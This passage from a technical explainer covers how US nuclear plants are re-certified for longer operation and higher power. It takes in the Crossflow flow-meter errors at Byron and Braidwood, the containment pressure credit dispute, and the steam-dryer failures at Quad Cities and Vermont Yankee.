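The steel structures inside the vessel receive far more neutrons than the vessel wall does. In 2016, inspectors at Indian Point 2 in New York examined the baffle bolts, which hold together the steel plates around the core. Of 832 bolts, 227 were damaged, missing or impossible to inspect. Irradiation, stress and hot water had together cracked the steel. The inspection was part of the aging management program for the plant's license renewal, and it found the damage as intended. But the plant had already been running with many defective bolts, and nobody had known how many before then.

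Neutron radiation can also damage concrete near the vessel by making the crystals in some kinds of stone swell and crack the cement around them. Much of the evidence comes from small samples in research reactors, which receive in months or a few years the dose that a plant's concrete receives over decades. The slower dose may do less damage if the cement has time to creep and relieve the stress, but researchers have little old, heavily irradiated concrete on which to test this.

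Concrete at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire has swelled because alkalis in the cement reacted with silica in the stone to form a gel that absorbs water and expands. The owner had large concrete beams made at the University of Texas with ingredients that would react quickly, and tested their strength as they swelled. A local group, C-10, argued that these beams did not adequately represent Seabrook's walls. The NRC's licensing board largely accepted the tests in 2020 but imposed extra monitoring, which was a sensible response to that concern.

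Cable insulation becomes brittle through heat and radiation, and it must still work in the steam of an accident at the end of its life. Laboratories bake samples to age them quickly, irradiate them, and then expose them to accident conditions. To convert days in the oven into years in the plant, engineers commonly use the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the plant and the oven in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the aging reaction depends on temperature. For example, a hypothetical cable might operate in a room at 50°C and be tested in an oven at 120°C. If E is 1.0 electron volt, the cable ages about 600 times as fast in the oven, and 49 days there represent 80 years in the room. If E is actually 0.8, the same 49 days represent only 22 years. Such an error can arise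 because engineers measure E at high temperatures, where the reaction is fast enough to observe, and have to assume that it is the same at 50°C.

### Material from retired plants

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing material that has aged in a real plant. The alternative vessel limits depend partly on tests of material from real plants. To learn how many flaws manufacturers had left in vessel steel, researchers cut up material from plants that had never gone into full service, including Shoreham on Long Island. They combined the results with physical models and expert judgment. This showed the flaws much more accurately than ultrasonic inspection of working vessels could, but the material came from only a few vessels. That is one reason the NRC requires each owner to inspect its own vessel.

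Other projects have used material from plants with long service. Oak Ridge National Laboratory obtained vessel pieces and cable from Zion, a plant in Illinois that closed in 1998. An international project took steel from around the core of José Cabrera, a Spanish reactor that ran from 1968 to 2006, to study cracking and swelling. This material aged at the actual rate and under actual plant conditions, though its history is harder to reconstruct than that of a laboratory sample. Researchers most want to know about older plants, but Zion ran for about 25 years and José Cabrera for 38, and no retired plant can supply material with 80 years of service.

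### What specimens can and cannot show

Breaking a steel sample from a surveillance capsule provides some of the strongest evidence in re-certification. The test measures steel like the vessel's own, it can reveal the effects of radiation doses that the vessel wall has not yet reached, and the result can show that the owner's prediction was wrong.

The drawback of this early look is that the sample has aged too fast. In the embrittlement model in the Code of Federal Regulations, neutrons do more damage when they arrive slowly. If the hypothetical weld reached a fluence of 2 after 32 years at full power, the model would raise that figure by about 23 percent. It would make no such adjustment for a capsule collecting neutrons three times as fast. The capsule could therefore make the wall look slightly tougher than it is at the same measured fluence.

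Test specimens also cannot reveal where a vessel has flaws, or damage from a cause that the surveillance program does not cover. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, for example, leaking coolant corroded a deep cavity in the vessel's lid, far from the steel that the specimens represent.

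## Measurements and accident analyses for higher power

An owner can raise a reactor's power in a single refueling outage, whereas vessel steel turns brittle over decades. Because nearly every accident analysis starts from an assumed power, an uprate can reopen far more of the safety case than license renewal does. How much depends on the size of the uprate. For the smallest uprates, the owner may keep the existing accident analyses and change little more than a flow meter.

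### Three categories of uprate

The NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* describes three categories:

- A measurement uncertainty recapture uprate raises power by less than 2 percent. The owner measures power more accurately and uses the smaller error to justify running closer to the level already analyzed.
- A stretch uprate typically raises power by up to 7 percent, within the capacity that the designers built into the plant. The owner usually changes instrument settings but makes no major modifications.
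- An extended uprate is larger, and the NRC has approved increases of up to 20 percent. The owner has to modify or replace major equipment on the electricity-generating side of the plant, such as the high-pressure turbine, the main generator or the transformers.

The first entry in the NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* is a 5.5 percent increase for Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, from September 1977. The list omits increases at some older plants with provisional licenses, such as a 24 percent increase at Haddam Neck in 1969. By November 2021 the NRC had approved 172 uprates. Together they added about 24,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, or 8,000 MW of electricity, roughly the output of eight new reactors.

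| Category | Uprates approved, 1977–2021 | Share of the added heat |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | 73 | about one-seventh |
| Stretch | 65 | about one-third |
| Extended | 34 | about half |

The categories describe single uprates, and many reactors have had several. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania received a stretch uprate in 1994, a recapture uprate in 2002, an extended uprate in 2014 and another recapture uprate in 2017. None exceeded 12.4 percent, but together they allow the reactor to run about 22 percent above its original limit.

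### Recapturing measurement error

Operators cannot measure the heat of a reactor core directly. They work it out from the feedwater, the water that the plant pumps in to be boiled:

heat output = feedwater flow × (heat content of the steam − heat content of the feedwater)

Heat content here means energy per kilogram, which operators can calculate quite accurately from temperature and pressure. Flow is harder to measure, and a reading that is 1 percent too low makes the calculated power about 1 percent too low.

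Appendix K, the part of the regulations that prescribes pessimistic accident models, originally covered this error with a fixed allowance. An owner analyzing a loss-of-coolant accident had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power (NRC, 2007). The NRC later amended Appendix K so that an owner who demonstrates a smaller measurement error may assume a lower figure, though never less than the licensed power.

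Suppose a hypothetical reactor is licensed to produce 3,000 MW of heat, so its owner has analyzed accidents at 3,060 MW, which is 2 percent higher. The owner installs a better flow meter and shows that calculated power is now accurate to within 0.4 percent. The license limit can rise to about 3,048 MW, because 3,048 plus 0.4 percent is about 3,060. The owner gains 48 MW of heat, or about 16 MW of electricity, and the accident analysis still covers the plant.

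In this case the calculated cladding temperature stays the same, and so does the margin below its limit. The owner has given up an allowance for measurement error in exchange for more power, which is reasonable if the meter is as accurate as its maker claims. If the meter reads 2.5 percent low, the true power at the new limit would be about 3,124 MW, which is 64 MW above the analyzed power. At the old limit, the same error would have put the reactor only 15 MW above it.

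The NRC approved the first recapture uprate on its list, a 1 percent increase at Comanche Peak 2 in Texas, in September 1999. It approved 32 more between January 2001 and September 2003.

### The flow meters at Byron and Braidwood

The traditional flow meter is a venturi, a narrow throat in the pipe. Water speeds up in the throat and its pressure drops, and the size of the drop indicates the flow. Deposits in the throat make the meter read too high, so operators who rely on it unknowingly run the reactor below its limit. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, put the lost output at 0.5 to 3 percent.

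Ultrasonic meters send sound through the water and have no throat to foul. One model, Crossflow, tracks patterns of turbulence as the water carries them along the pipe. In spring 1999 the owner of Byron and Braidwood, two Illinois plants with two reactors each, installed Crossflow meters. According to the NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the company used them only to correct the venturi readings and recover lost output. The owner did not ask for an uprate, and the NRC did not specifically review the installation.

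The NRC learned of doubts about the meters in late 2002. At Byron 1, the flow in the main feedwater pipe did not match the sum of the flows in the four pipes that branch from it, and some signals looked abnormal. Further tests in 2003 showed that the meters could read too low, so the reactors might have been running above their licensed power. The owner reported to the NRC that Byron 2 might have exceeded its limit by about 0.6 percent.

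In August 2003 the owner stopped using the meters at both Byron reactors and at Braidwood 2. It kept those at Braidwood 1 because they had performed as expected in tests, but later took them out of service too. By then some of the meters had been in use for more than four years.

The problem extended beyond Illinois. In March 2004, 30 American reactors used Crossflow, 17 of them to recover lost output and 13 to support recapture uprates. The NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, an internal note, reports that the meter had led six plants to operate above licensed power. In some cases the excess was about 2.5 percent, according to an NRC (2007) press release.

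In January 2004, the NRC approved a recapture uprate from 1,500 to 1,524 MW at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska. Westinghouse, which marketed the Crossflow meter, then told the plant's owner that the meter might not be accurate enough. The owner had not yet raised the power and asked for its old limit back. The NRC restored it in May.

### The NRC's response

The NRC had approved Crossflow for general use in March 2000, finding that it could achieve its stated accuracy if plants strictly followed the maker's guidelines. NRC records show that Caldon, which made a rival ultrasonic meter, had already written to the agency in February 2000 to question that accuracy, and that its chief executive put the case to the staff in person. Caldon stood to gain if the NRC rejected Crossflow, so the staff had reason to treat its objections with some caution. But the staff could have checked these technical objections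 whatever Caldon's motive, and the internal note later conceded that the 2000 evaluations had not dealt adequately with how water flows in the pipes.

In September 2007 the NRC suspended its approval for new and future uses of Westinghouse's flow meter. It mainly criticized Westinghouse for calibrating the meter in a laboratory and assuming that the results would apply in a power plant, where the pipes are laid out differently and equipment makes noise. Plants did not regularly check the meter against an instrument traceable to a national standard. The NRC also wanted clearer limits on the flows and pipe layouts for which a calibration was valid.

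The agency did not order existing users to remove their meters, or even to reply in writing, but it expected them to consider the new information and correct any deficiencies. A stricter staff draft had found Crossflow unacceptable both for uprates and for recovering lost output. The NRC justified the milder course by saying that the error had low safety significance. In its experience, a few percent of extra power only slightly worsened the calculated consequences of an accident, and the results had margin below their limits.

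This argument is convincing for the plants that were only recovering lost output. Their accident analyses still assumed 102 percent power, so an excess of 2.5 percent took them only half a percent above the analyzed power. The argument is weaker for the 13 reactors with recapture uprates, because their owners had already used most of the 2 percent allowance to raise power. That left the NRC relying on margin elsewhere in the analysis, and an owner may use up some of that margin in a later uprate.

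The problem at Byron 1 was discovered because two sets of readings differed when they should have agreed. Repeating the accident analysis would not have revealed it, because the analyst starts from the licensed power and adds an allowance. In February 2014 the NRC approved recapture uprates of 1.6 percent for all four Byron and Braidwood reactors, after a review that included the owner's guidance for keeping them within their power limits.

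### What changes when power rises by a fifth

For an extended uprate, the old analyses no longer cover the plant. The NRC's *Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants* explains that the owner gets more heat from the core by loading uranium that is slightly more enriched or by replacing a larger share of the fuel at each refueling. In many boiling-water reactors, the hottest fuel rods run no hotter than before because the owner spreads the power more evenly, drawing the extra heat from rods that previously produced less. The calculated peak cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant accident may therefore change very little.

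A reactor that makes 20 percent more heat needs roughly 20 percent more feedwater and produces that much more steam. If the pipes stay the same size, the water and steam move faster. The force of a flow grows with the square of its speed, so a 20 percent increase in speed raises the force by 44 percent (1.2² = 1.44), which can increase vibration and wear pipe walls faster. At some uprated plants, vibration has cracked steam dryers, which remove water droplets from the steam.

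Decay heat rises in proportion to power, so after a 20 percent uprate the emergency systems have to remove 20 percent more of it. If the coolers stay the same, the containment and the water inside it get hotter. The core also holds more of the short-lived radioactive material that dominates many dose calculations, so calculated doses tend to rise.

At higher power, more neutrons reach the vessel wall, but this may matter less than one would expect. For the hypothetical weld in the discussion of test specimens, 15 percent more neutrons over 40 years raised the reference temperature by only 3°F, because the embrittlement curve had already flattened. An owner whose vessel is near its limit would still have to account for that increase.

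An uprate also leaves operators less time to act. Suppose a 3,000 MW reactor loses its supply of cooling water an hour after shutdown, when decay heat is about 1.5 percent of full power, or 45 MW. That is enough to boil away about 20 kilograms of water a second, so 60 tonnes of water above the fuel would last about 50 minutes, ignoring the slow decline in decay heat. After a 20 percent uprate, decay heat at the same moment would be 54 MW and the water would last about 42 minutes. If the operators need 35 minutes to start another pump, the uprate cuts their spare time by more than half, from 15 minutes to 7.

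### What the owner must analyze again

NRC staff review extended uprates under a document called Review Standard RS-001, issued in December 2003 and endorsed by the ACRS, the NRC's expert panel. It divides the plant into technical areas and points reviewers to the acceptance criteria for each. The owner's application has to cover, among other things:

- embrittlement of the vessel, corrosion, and the wear of pipes by faster flow;
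- stress and vibration in pipes, supports and the structures inside the vessel;
- electrical equipment that must work in the hotter or more radioactive conditions of an accident;
- instrument settings, such as the power level at which the reactor shuts down automatically;
- pressure and temperature in the containment after a pipe break;
- the fuel's behavior in loss-of-coolant accidents and other postulated events, including failure to shut down on demand;
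- radiation doses to the public and to workers;
- the time that operators have for the actions the analyses rely on;
- the tests the owner will run as it raises power;
- the effect on the plant's estimated risk.

A power uprate review is much wider than a license renewal review and includes active equipment such as pumps and valves. But, as in renewal, the acceptance limits and the basic design generally stay the same.

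Stretch uprates have no review standard of their own. According to the NRC's *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates*, owners had already completed most of the available stretch uprates and the agency expected few more applications, so its staff rely on earlier approvals together with RS-001. Using earlier approvals saves work, but it also carries over any mistakes in them.

### Counting on containment pressure

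One dispute over extended uprates concerned emergency pumps in boiling-water reactors. These pumps draw water from the suppression pool, a large body of water inside the containment that condenses steam from a broken pipe. After an accident, the pool heats up. If the water entering a pump is too close to boiling, bubbles form and collapse inside the pump, which is called cavitation, and the pump loses flow or suffers damage.

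To prevent cavitation, the pressure at the pump inlet must be a certain amount higher than the pressure at which the water would boil. Suppose a pump needs a difference of 10.5 pounds per square inch (psi). Before the accident, the air in the containment presses on the pool at 14.7 psi. The height of the water above the pump adds 4.2 psi, after subtracting the pressure lost to friction in the pipes, for a total of 18.9 psi.

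| Invented pump | Before uprate | After uprate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pool temperature | 180°F | 195°F |
| Pressure at the pump inlet | 18.9 psi | 18.9 psi |
| Pressure at which the water boils | 7.5 psi | 10.4 psi |
| Difference (10.5 psi needed) | 11.4 psi | 8.5 psi |

After the uprate, the pump falls 2 psi short of the inlet pressure it needs. The owner could install a larger heat exchanger to keep the pool cooler, or a pump that tolerates hotter water. The owner could also argue that the accident itself would fill the containment with steam and hot gas, raising the pressure by more than 2 psi, and ask the NRC to let it count 2 psi of that rise. This allowance, called containment pressure credit, makes the calculation pass without any change to the equipment.

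The objection is that the credit makes one barrier depend on another. The pumps protect the fuel cladding, and the containment is supposed to hold if the cladding fails. Suppose a containment valve sticks open during the accident. A plant that doesn't rely on the credit would have a leaking containment but an intact core. In a plant that does, the loss of pressure may make the pumps cavitate and the core overheat while the containment is open to the outside, so a single fault could defeat two barriers that are supposed to protect the public independently. Operators could also remove pressure the pumps need by spraying water into the containment, which is normally a helpful step.

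Under NRC guidance from 1970, designers were not supposed to count on any rise in containment pressure. Some older plants needed the credit anyway, and the agency came to grant it case by case. Supporters had a good argument for expecting the pressure to rise, because the steam that heats the pool also pressurizes the containment. In the standard analysis, analysts also deliberately choose inputs that make the pool as hot as possible and the containment pressure as low as possible, even though those inputs could not all be true at once. A realistic calculation might show that the pumps need little or no help from the added pressure.

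Vermont Yankee's 20 percent uprate relied on the credit. The state of Vermont objected, but the ACRS recommended approval in January 2006, and the NRC approved the uprate that March. But as more owners sought the credit, including the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) for its three Browns Ferry reactors in Alabama, the ACRS argued that the NRC should grant it only where the owner could show that changing the plant to avoid needing it was impractical.

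NRC staff preferred to keep allowing credit for containment accident pressure, with better treatment of the uncertainties in the pump calculations. In 2011 the commissioners sided with the staff. *Power Uprate Review Readiness*, a presentation by Nakanishi, an NRC licensing official, lists containment accident pressure among the technical issues the agency has resolved.

Browns Ferry lends some support to the ACRS's position. TVA applied for the large uprate in 2004, later withdrew the application, and submitted a new one in 2015 that did not rely on containment pressure. The NRC approved a 14.3 percent increase for all three reactors in August 2017. TVA had found a practical way to do without the credit, at least at that plant, even though the commissioners had not required owners to look for one.

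The staff's approach would still be reasonable if the chance of an open containment during a pipe break is low enough, but calculating whether the pump has enough pressure does not estimate that chance. The invented pump passes with 2 psi of credit, just as it would with a larger heat exchanger, and the passing result does not show that the two plants fail differently.

### The present wave of applications

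The NRC approved no uprates between November 2021 and May 2025, when it last updated its list. Owners have since become much more interested. Nakanishi reported that 70 percent of sites were considering one or more uprates, with a combined gain of 3,000 MW of electricity. As of March 2026, the NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* forecast about 30 applications by 2032, for a total of about 2,400 MW. Most were for extended uprates.

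Large electricity users are helping pay for uprates. Patel (2026), in *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*, reported a 20-year agreement between Google and Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, covering uprates at 11 reactors. That agreement and a similar one with Amazon total about 1,080 MW and more than $7 billion of investment, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026).

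The federal government is lending money too. An executive order calls for 5,000 MW of uprates at existing reactors, and in March 2026 the Department of Energy started a program, UPRISE, to reach 5,000 MW by 2029 through uprates, longer operation and the restart of closed plants. The department can finance up to 80 percent of the eligible cost of an uprate. In October it conditionally committed to lend Constellation up to $5 billion for work at eight plants, which would add nearly 1,100 MW, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026). The eight include Byron, Braidwood and Calvert Cliffs, the first plant on the NRC's list.

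Vistra, another operator, had received a conditional commitment of up to $4.2 billion a few weeks earlier. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026) says the money would support 433 MW of uprates at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania and at Davis-Besse and Perry in Ohio, along with 20 more years of operation at each plant. Uprates and longer operation go together financially because an owner that spends heavily on new turbines wants many years to earn the money back.

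Hatch, a two-reactor plant in Georgia, is also combining longer licenses with higher power. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, reports that the NRC has extended the plant's licenses to 2054 and 2058 and that uprates would begin in 2029 and 2030. Both reactors already run about 15 percent above their original power after three earlier uprates each. The NRC reviews renewal and uprate applications separately, although the same vessel, pipes and cables have to withstand the extra years and the extra power together.

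None of these loans is final. Constellation has not decided to go ahead with every uprate, and both companies must first meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions. Still, the customers and the government have made commitments before the NRC has seen most of the safety analyses. The NRC does not have to approve anything as a result, but these commitments make a refusal or a long delay more expensive.

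### Twelve-month reviews

Executive Order 14300 also directs the NRC to shorten its reviews. Vermont Yankee's review took about two and a half years. *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, the Nuclear Energy Institute's summary of meetings with NRC staff in December 2025, gives a proposed timeline of 12 months for an extended uprate under the order.

To save time, the staff plan to sort the technical areas of each application by how much review they are likely to need. Owners may bundle several requests into one application, or submit linked applications whose reviews overlap. The staff also expect that most uprates will not need ACRS review.

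Some questions do not have to be reviewed for every plant. In a loss-of-coolant accident, fuel pellets that have been in the reactor a long time can break into small fragments, collect where the cladding has swollen, and spill out if it bursts. According to the institute, boiling-water reactors of a certain kind will not have to address this problem if they stay below 122 percent of their original power, keep their existing fuel design and do not burn the fuel beyond a stated limit. The industry expects similar treatment for other plants.

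A sorted review makes sense when an application closely resembles dozens that the NRC has already examined. Reviewers have limited time, and many of the hours they spend confirming routine results could go to unusual ones. Twelve months may be plenty for a well-prepared application, and long reviews in the past included time that owners spent answering questions or redoing poor analyses.

It can be hard to tell which changes are routine. In 2003 a Crossflow meter would have seemed suitable for light review, because the NRC had approved the design and the owner had calculated its uncertainty by an accepted method. The unusual steam figure at San Onofre would have stood out only when compared with figures from other plants. A sorting system would need to send such outliers to a specialist, even when the owner has labeled the change routine.

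### What re-analysis at higher power can and cannot show

A sound re-analysis shows that a plant at its new power would stay within the acceptance limits in the accidents on the list. It can also expose a weak point before the owner spends money. For example, if a calculation shows that the suppression pool will be too hot for the pumps, an engineer can redesign the cooling on paper.

Owners raise power in steps after an extended uprate, and at each step they can compare measured steam flow, pressure and vibration with the analysts' predictions. A wrong prediction about a turbine or a pipe may show up within days. Accident predictions are not tested this way, so confidence in them has to come from smaller experiments and the quality of the model.

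The test during the power increase also covers only the conditions the owner measures and the time spent at each step. A part that vibrates slightly too much may survive every step and crack from fatigue months later. Extended uprates put much of their added load on steam and feedwater equipment, some of which has no safety function and gets little attention in an accident analysis. If a piece of this equipment breaks off, it may cause a safety problem that is not among the listed accidents.

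## What operation after approval revealed

A piece of equipment with no safety function broke up at Quad Cities, an Illinois plant with two boiling-water reactors. On December 21, 2001, the NRC allowed the owner, Exelon, to raise each reactor's heat output by 17.8 percent, from 2,511 to 2,957 MW. The damage began within about three months of operation at higher power, and Exelon took four years to remove the cause.

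### Repeated failures at Quad Cities

The equipment was the steam dryer, a large stainless-steel assembly at the top of the reactor vessel. Wet steam passes between its vanes, which catch the droplets and drain them away. The dryer does nothing to prevent or control an accident, but it has to stay intact because loose metal could jam a valve or damage the core.

The NRC (2003) reconstructed the first two failures from plant records during a special inspection. After the uprate, the steam leaving Unit 2 carried about 0.03 percent moisture, and in May 2002 chemists cut their sampling from weekly to monthly. On June 8 the moisture jumped to 0.30 percent. It reached 0.74 percent on June 20, and operators lowered the power to the pre-uprate limit. They shut the reactor down in July, after fragments of the dryer had entered the steam pipes and disturbed the flow readings.

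A cover plate a quarter of an inch thick had broken from high-cycle fatigue, which is cracking under a very large number of small stresses. Engineers concluded that pressure waves of about 180 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) had matched the plate's natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates most readily. Exelon installed a plate twice as thick and returned to the higher power level within two weeks. But the engineers had studied only the area around the plate, not what vibration might do to the rest of the dryer.

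In May 2003 the moisture rose again. Exelon's engineers at the plant argued that large pieces were unlikely to break off, because they thought the cause was the same as before and the new plate was stronger. Engineers at headquarters suspected a new cause and thought loose parts were becoming more likely. The two groups talked many times before Exelon approved continued operation but did not explore this difference. When the reactor shut down in June, the new plate was intact, but another part of the dryer had a nine-foot crack, and several braces had broken.

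This time the engineers blamed slower vibrations, below 50 Hz. They replaced the cracked steel with plate one inch thick, which raised that panel's natural frequency from 24 to 67 Hz. This reduced the calculated stress enough that the steel should never crack from fatigue. NRC inspectors accepted the repair as adequate "at least for the remainder of the current fuel cycle". That limit was sensible because the search for the root cause was unfinished.

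Unit 1's dryer failed that autumn. According to the NRC (2004), a piece about 6.5 by 9 inches was missing, and marks on a pump suggested that the piece had passed through it and settled at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Exelon never found it. Vibration had also badly damaged a relief valve, which, unlike the dryer, has a safety function.

Unit 2's dryer had cracked again by February 2004, partly in areas Exelon had already modified, according to *Status Report on Power Uprates* by the NRC's senior staff official (Reyes, 2004). Exelon then agreed to keep both reactors at their pre-uprate power, except for short tests, until it could justify going higher. Its Dresden plant, which had two similar reactors and nearly the same uprate, also had cracked dryers, but none had broken apart.

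### How faster steam shook the dryer

The vibration started in the pipes that carry steam to the turbine. Relief and safety valves sit on short pipes that branch off these steam lines. When a valve is closed, its branch is a dead end, and steam rushing past the opening can produce a tone, like blowing across the top of a bottle. Exelon's *Quad Cities Unit 2 Main Steam Line Acoustic Source Identification* traced the largest pressure waves to these branches.

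The steam forms small swirls at the opening, at a rate that rises with its speed. The branch also has a natural tone, which depends on its length. Roughly:

swirl frequency = 0.4 × steam speed / branch diameter

branch frequency = speed of sound in steam / (4 × branch length)

When the two frequencies match, each swirl reinforces the wave already in the branch, and the wave can become very strong. It then travels back up the steam line and shakes the dryer.

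Suppose a branch is 0.8 meters long and 0.15 meters wide, and sound travels through the steam at 490 meters a second. Its natural tone is about 153 Hz. Before an uprate, steam passes the branch at 50 meters a second and forms swirls at 133 Hz. An 18 percent uprate raises the steam speed to 59 meters a second and the swirl frequency to 157 Hz, close to the natural tone. A 5 percent uprate would raise the swirl frequency only to 140 Hz.

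An 18 percent increase in flow speed raises the ordinary force of the flow by about 39 percent. Resonance can increase the load far more, and it can appear suddenly as power rises, so an owner cannot safely extrapolate from a successful small uprate to a larger one.

### Why the approval analysis missed it

The ACRS, the NRC's expert panel, had supported the uprate. At the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 512th Meeting* (2004), one member recalled that the committee's main worry about faster flow had been pipe corrosion, and that vibration had been a much smaller concern. NRC staff said analysts had used a fairly simple method that treated the load on the dryer as steady. A calculation with a steady load includes no frequencies, so it cannot reveal a resonance. The staff had also assumed that a cracked dryer was unlikely to shed metal. In its notice to owners, the NRC said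 that owners and the agency had both given less attention to equipment without a safety function.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Snap, Crackle, Pop* (2004) quotes a statement in which Exelon blamed a lack of industry experience with this kind of dryer failure. The advocacy group called the uprate an experiment. William Shack, an ACRS member, called the case an engineering failure, because everyone knew that flowing steam can make metal vibrate and the committee had heard that the analysis was satisfactory. Shack's criticism seems fair. Some dryers had also cracked in the early years of other boiling-water reactors, so there was reason to suspect that this part could fail.

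The committee's chairman, Mario Bonaca, raised the concern that if analysts had misjudged a part that carries steam every day, they might also have misjudged parts that bear the extra force only in an accident. Another member replied that the pressure behind a pipe break would be the same after this kind of uprate, but agreed that faster steam would put more strain on the valves that must stop it. Years of normal operation would not test those valves under accident conditions.

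### The scale models and the instrumented dryer

General Electric, which had designed the reactors, tested a scale model of the dryer and steam lines that produced strong pressure waves between 130 and 230 Hz. But the NRC inspectors found that small changes in the layout of the steam lines changed the frequency and strength of the waves. General Electric could therefore use the model to identify frequencies to avoid, but not to predict how strongly the real plant would vibrate. The model was also unsuitable for studying vibrations below 50 Hz, where sensors on dryers at other plants had recorded strong vibrations.

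In May 2005 Exelon installed stronger dryers in both reactors. It fitted the Unit 2 dryer with pressure sensors at 27 locations, along with sensors for strain and acceleration, according to an engineering report in the NRC's files. Engineers could then compare the measured load on the dryer with the load they calculated from strain gauges on the steam lines. If the calculation proved accurate, other owners could estimate the load on their dryers without putting sensors inside the vessel.

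The stronger dryers did not reduce the vibration in the steam lines. Reyes (2006) reported in *Status Report on Power Uprates* that Exelon found serious damage to relief valves at both reactors around the turn of the year. Exelon concluded that the valves had deteriorated because it had gone several years without addressing the source of the vibration. In spring 2006 it also found a large crack in Unit 2's new dryer, which it attributed to excessive stress during a difficult installation.

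That spring, Exelon finally modified the valve branches by attaching side pipes that changed their resonant frequency and absorbed some of the sound. Engineers had developed the design with small-scale tests. Measurements in the plant showed less vibration at the full uprated power than there had been at the original power, and both reactors then returned to the higher power.

The later diagnosis means the 2003 explanation was at best incomplete. The calculation behind each early repair might have been correct for the load the engineers assumed, but they needed measurements from the operating plant to find the source of that load.

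The NRC considered it very unlikely that loose dryer parts would prevent a safe shutdown, and no accident resulted. But the damaged relief valves were safety equipment, so the consequences went beyond lost output and repair bills.

### New guidance on vibration

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.20 describes how to check a reactor's internal parts for harmful vibration. A 2007 revision added advice on steam dryers and steam-line components. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that two sentences of justification were not enough for such an expansion, especially for pressurized-water reactors. The NRC's *Staff Responses to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1163* cites the vibration at Quad Cities and similar vibration at Palo Verde, a pressurized-water plant in Arizona.

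The institute also objected to continued monitoring after startup. The staff answered that experience at Quad Cities and Dresden had shown that damage might not appear until long after a power increase, so owners should keep collecting data at full power and inspect components during later outages. The staff had the better argument, because Unit 2's first failure came about three months after its uprate and the second came almost a year after the first repair.

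Industry engineers developed their own methods. *Methodologies for Demonstrating Steam Dryer Integrity for Power Uprate* (2008), from EPRI, the industry's research institute, describes how to screen steam lines for possible resonance, measure pressure waves with strain gauges and calculate the stress on the dryer. EPRI engineer John Hosler later told Nuclear Engineering International that dryer problems do not always result from uprates.

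The NRC also raised the planned effort for an extended uprate review from 3,900 to 5,000 staff hours. It told the owners of Hope Creek and Susquehanna that they had not yet shown that their dryers would stay intact. The fourth revision of the NRC's guide, *Comprehensive Vibration Assessment Program for Reactor Internals During Preoperational and Startup Testing* (2017), includes more advice on vibration and sound. It does not apply to uprates that the NRC had already approved, unless the owner chooses to use it.

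### Raising power in steps at Vermont Yankee

Vermont Yankee's owner, Entergy, began a 20 percent uprate in March 2006, while Exelon was still working on the valve branches. The plant's dryer was similar to the ones that had cracked at Dresden. The NRC made monitoring the dryer a condition of the license.

*Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006) describes how the plant raised its power in steps. Operators could raise the heat output by no more than 16 MW an hour, and they checked the steam dryer data hourly. After every 40 MW, or 2.5 percent of the original power, they held the power steady for 4 hours. After every 80 MW they held it for 96 hours, while staff walked through the plant looking for vibration and engineers recalculated the stress on the dryer.

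Strain gauges on the four steam lines measured how much the pipes stretched as pressure waves passed. Engineers used these readings to calculate the pressure on the dryer and then the stress in its steel. They set two limits on the strain readings at each frequency. Operators had to reduce power if the readings reached the upper limit, which corresponded to the engineering code's fatigue limit of 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi). If the readings reached the lower limit, set at 80 percent of that level, operators had to stop raising power until an evaluation justified continuing.

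| Date in 2006 | Power (original = 100%) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 100% | Entergy begins raising power |
| March 5 | 105% | Strain in one steam line reaches the pause level |
| March 31 | 105% | NRC staff do not object to 110% |
| April 6 | 112.5% | Strain in the same line reaches the pause level again |
| April 21 | 112.5% | NRC staff do not object to 115% |
| April 25 | 115% | NRC clears the plant to continue to 120% |
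| Soon after | 117.5% | Strain and steam moisture reach pause levels |
| May 5 | 120% | Plant reaches full uprated power |

During the first pause, Entergy improved its strain measurements and its model, then raised the strain limits. It calculated that even if the readings reached the new upper limit in all four lines, the stress at the dryer's most vulnerable point would be 9,866 psi. That is about 27 percent below the fatigue limit, although Manoly's memo puts the difference at about 40 percent.

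A peak at 143 Hz caused the second pause. This time Entergy increased its estimate of one source of error in the model from 15 to 25 percent, as Manoly explained in a second memo. The larger estimate lowered the strain limits at most frequencies, but Entergy raised them at the frequencies where the plant had resonated. It argued that those peaks added little to the total stress, and the NRC staff agreed.

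Raising a strain limit after it was reached did not change the fatigue limit. The strain limits were only a way to estimate whether the dryer was close to the fatigue limit, so better data could justify revising them. The calculated stress at the vulnerable point was also still low, with pressure waves contributing 2,688 psi and turbulent flow another 599 psi.

The model was the weak point. At the second pause, Entergy admitted that one error was larger than it had assumed at the first pause, and the NRC was still reviewing how to treat the uncertainties. The staff had one useful outside check, a comparison of Vermont Yankee's steam lines with those at Quad Cities. In the high-frequency range that mattered most, Vermont Yankee's strain limits were below the levels measured at Quad Cities Unit 2.

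The pauses during the power increase gave people time to examine a problem before it grew, but the increase was too short to rule out slow fatigue. At 143 Hz, a part vibrates more than 12 million times a day. A crack that needed a billion cycles to form would appear after about 80 days, but Entergy reached full power in 62 days.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse vessel head

Unlike the unfamiliar damage that appeared at Quad Cities soon after a change, the damage at Davis-Besse in Ohio was of a familiar kind and grew for years while the plant was still well within its first 40-year license.

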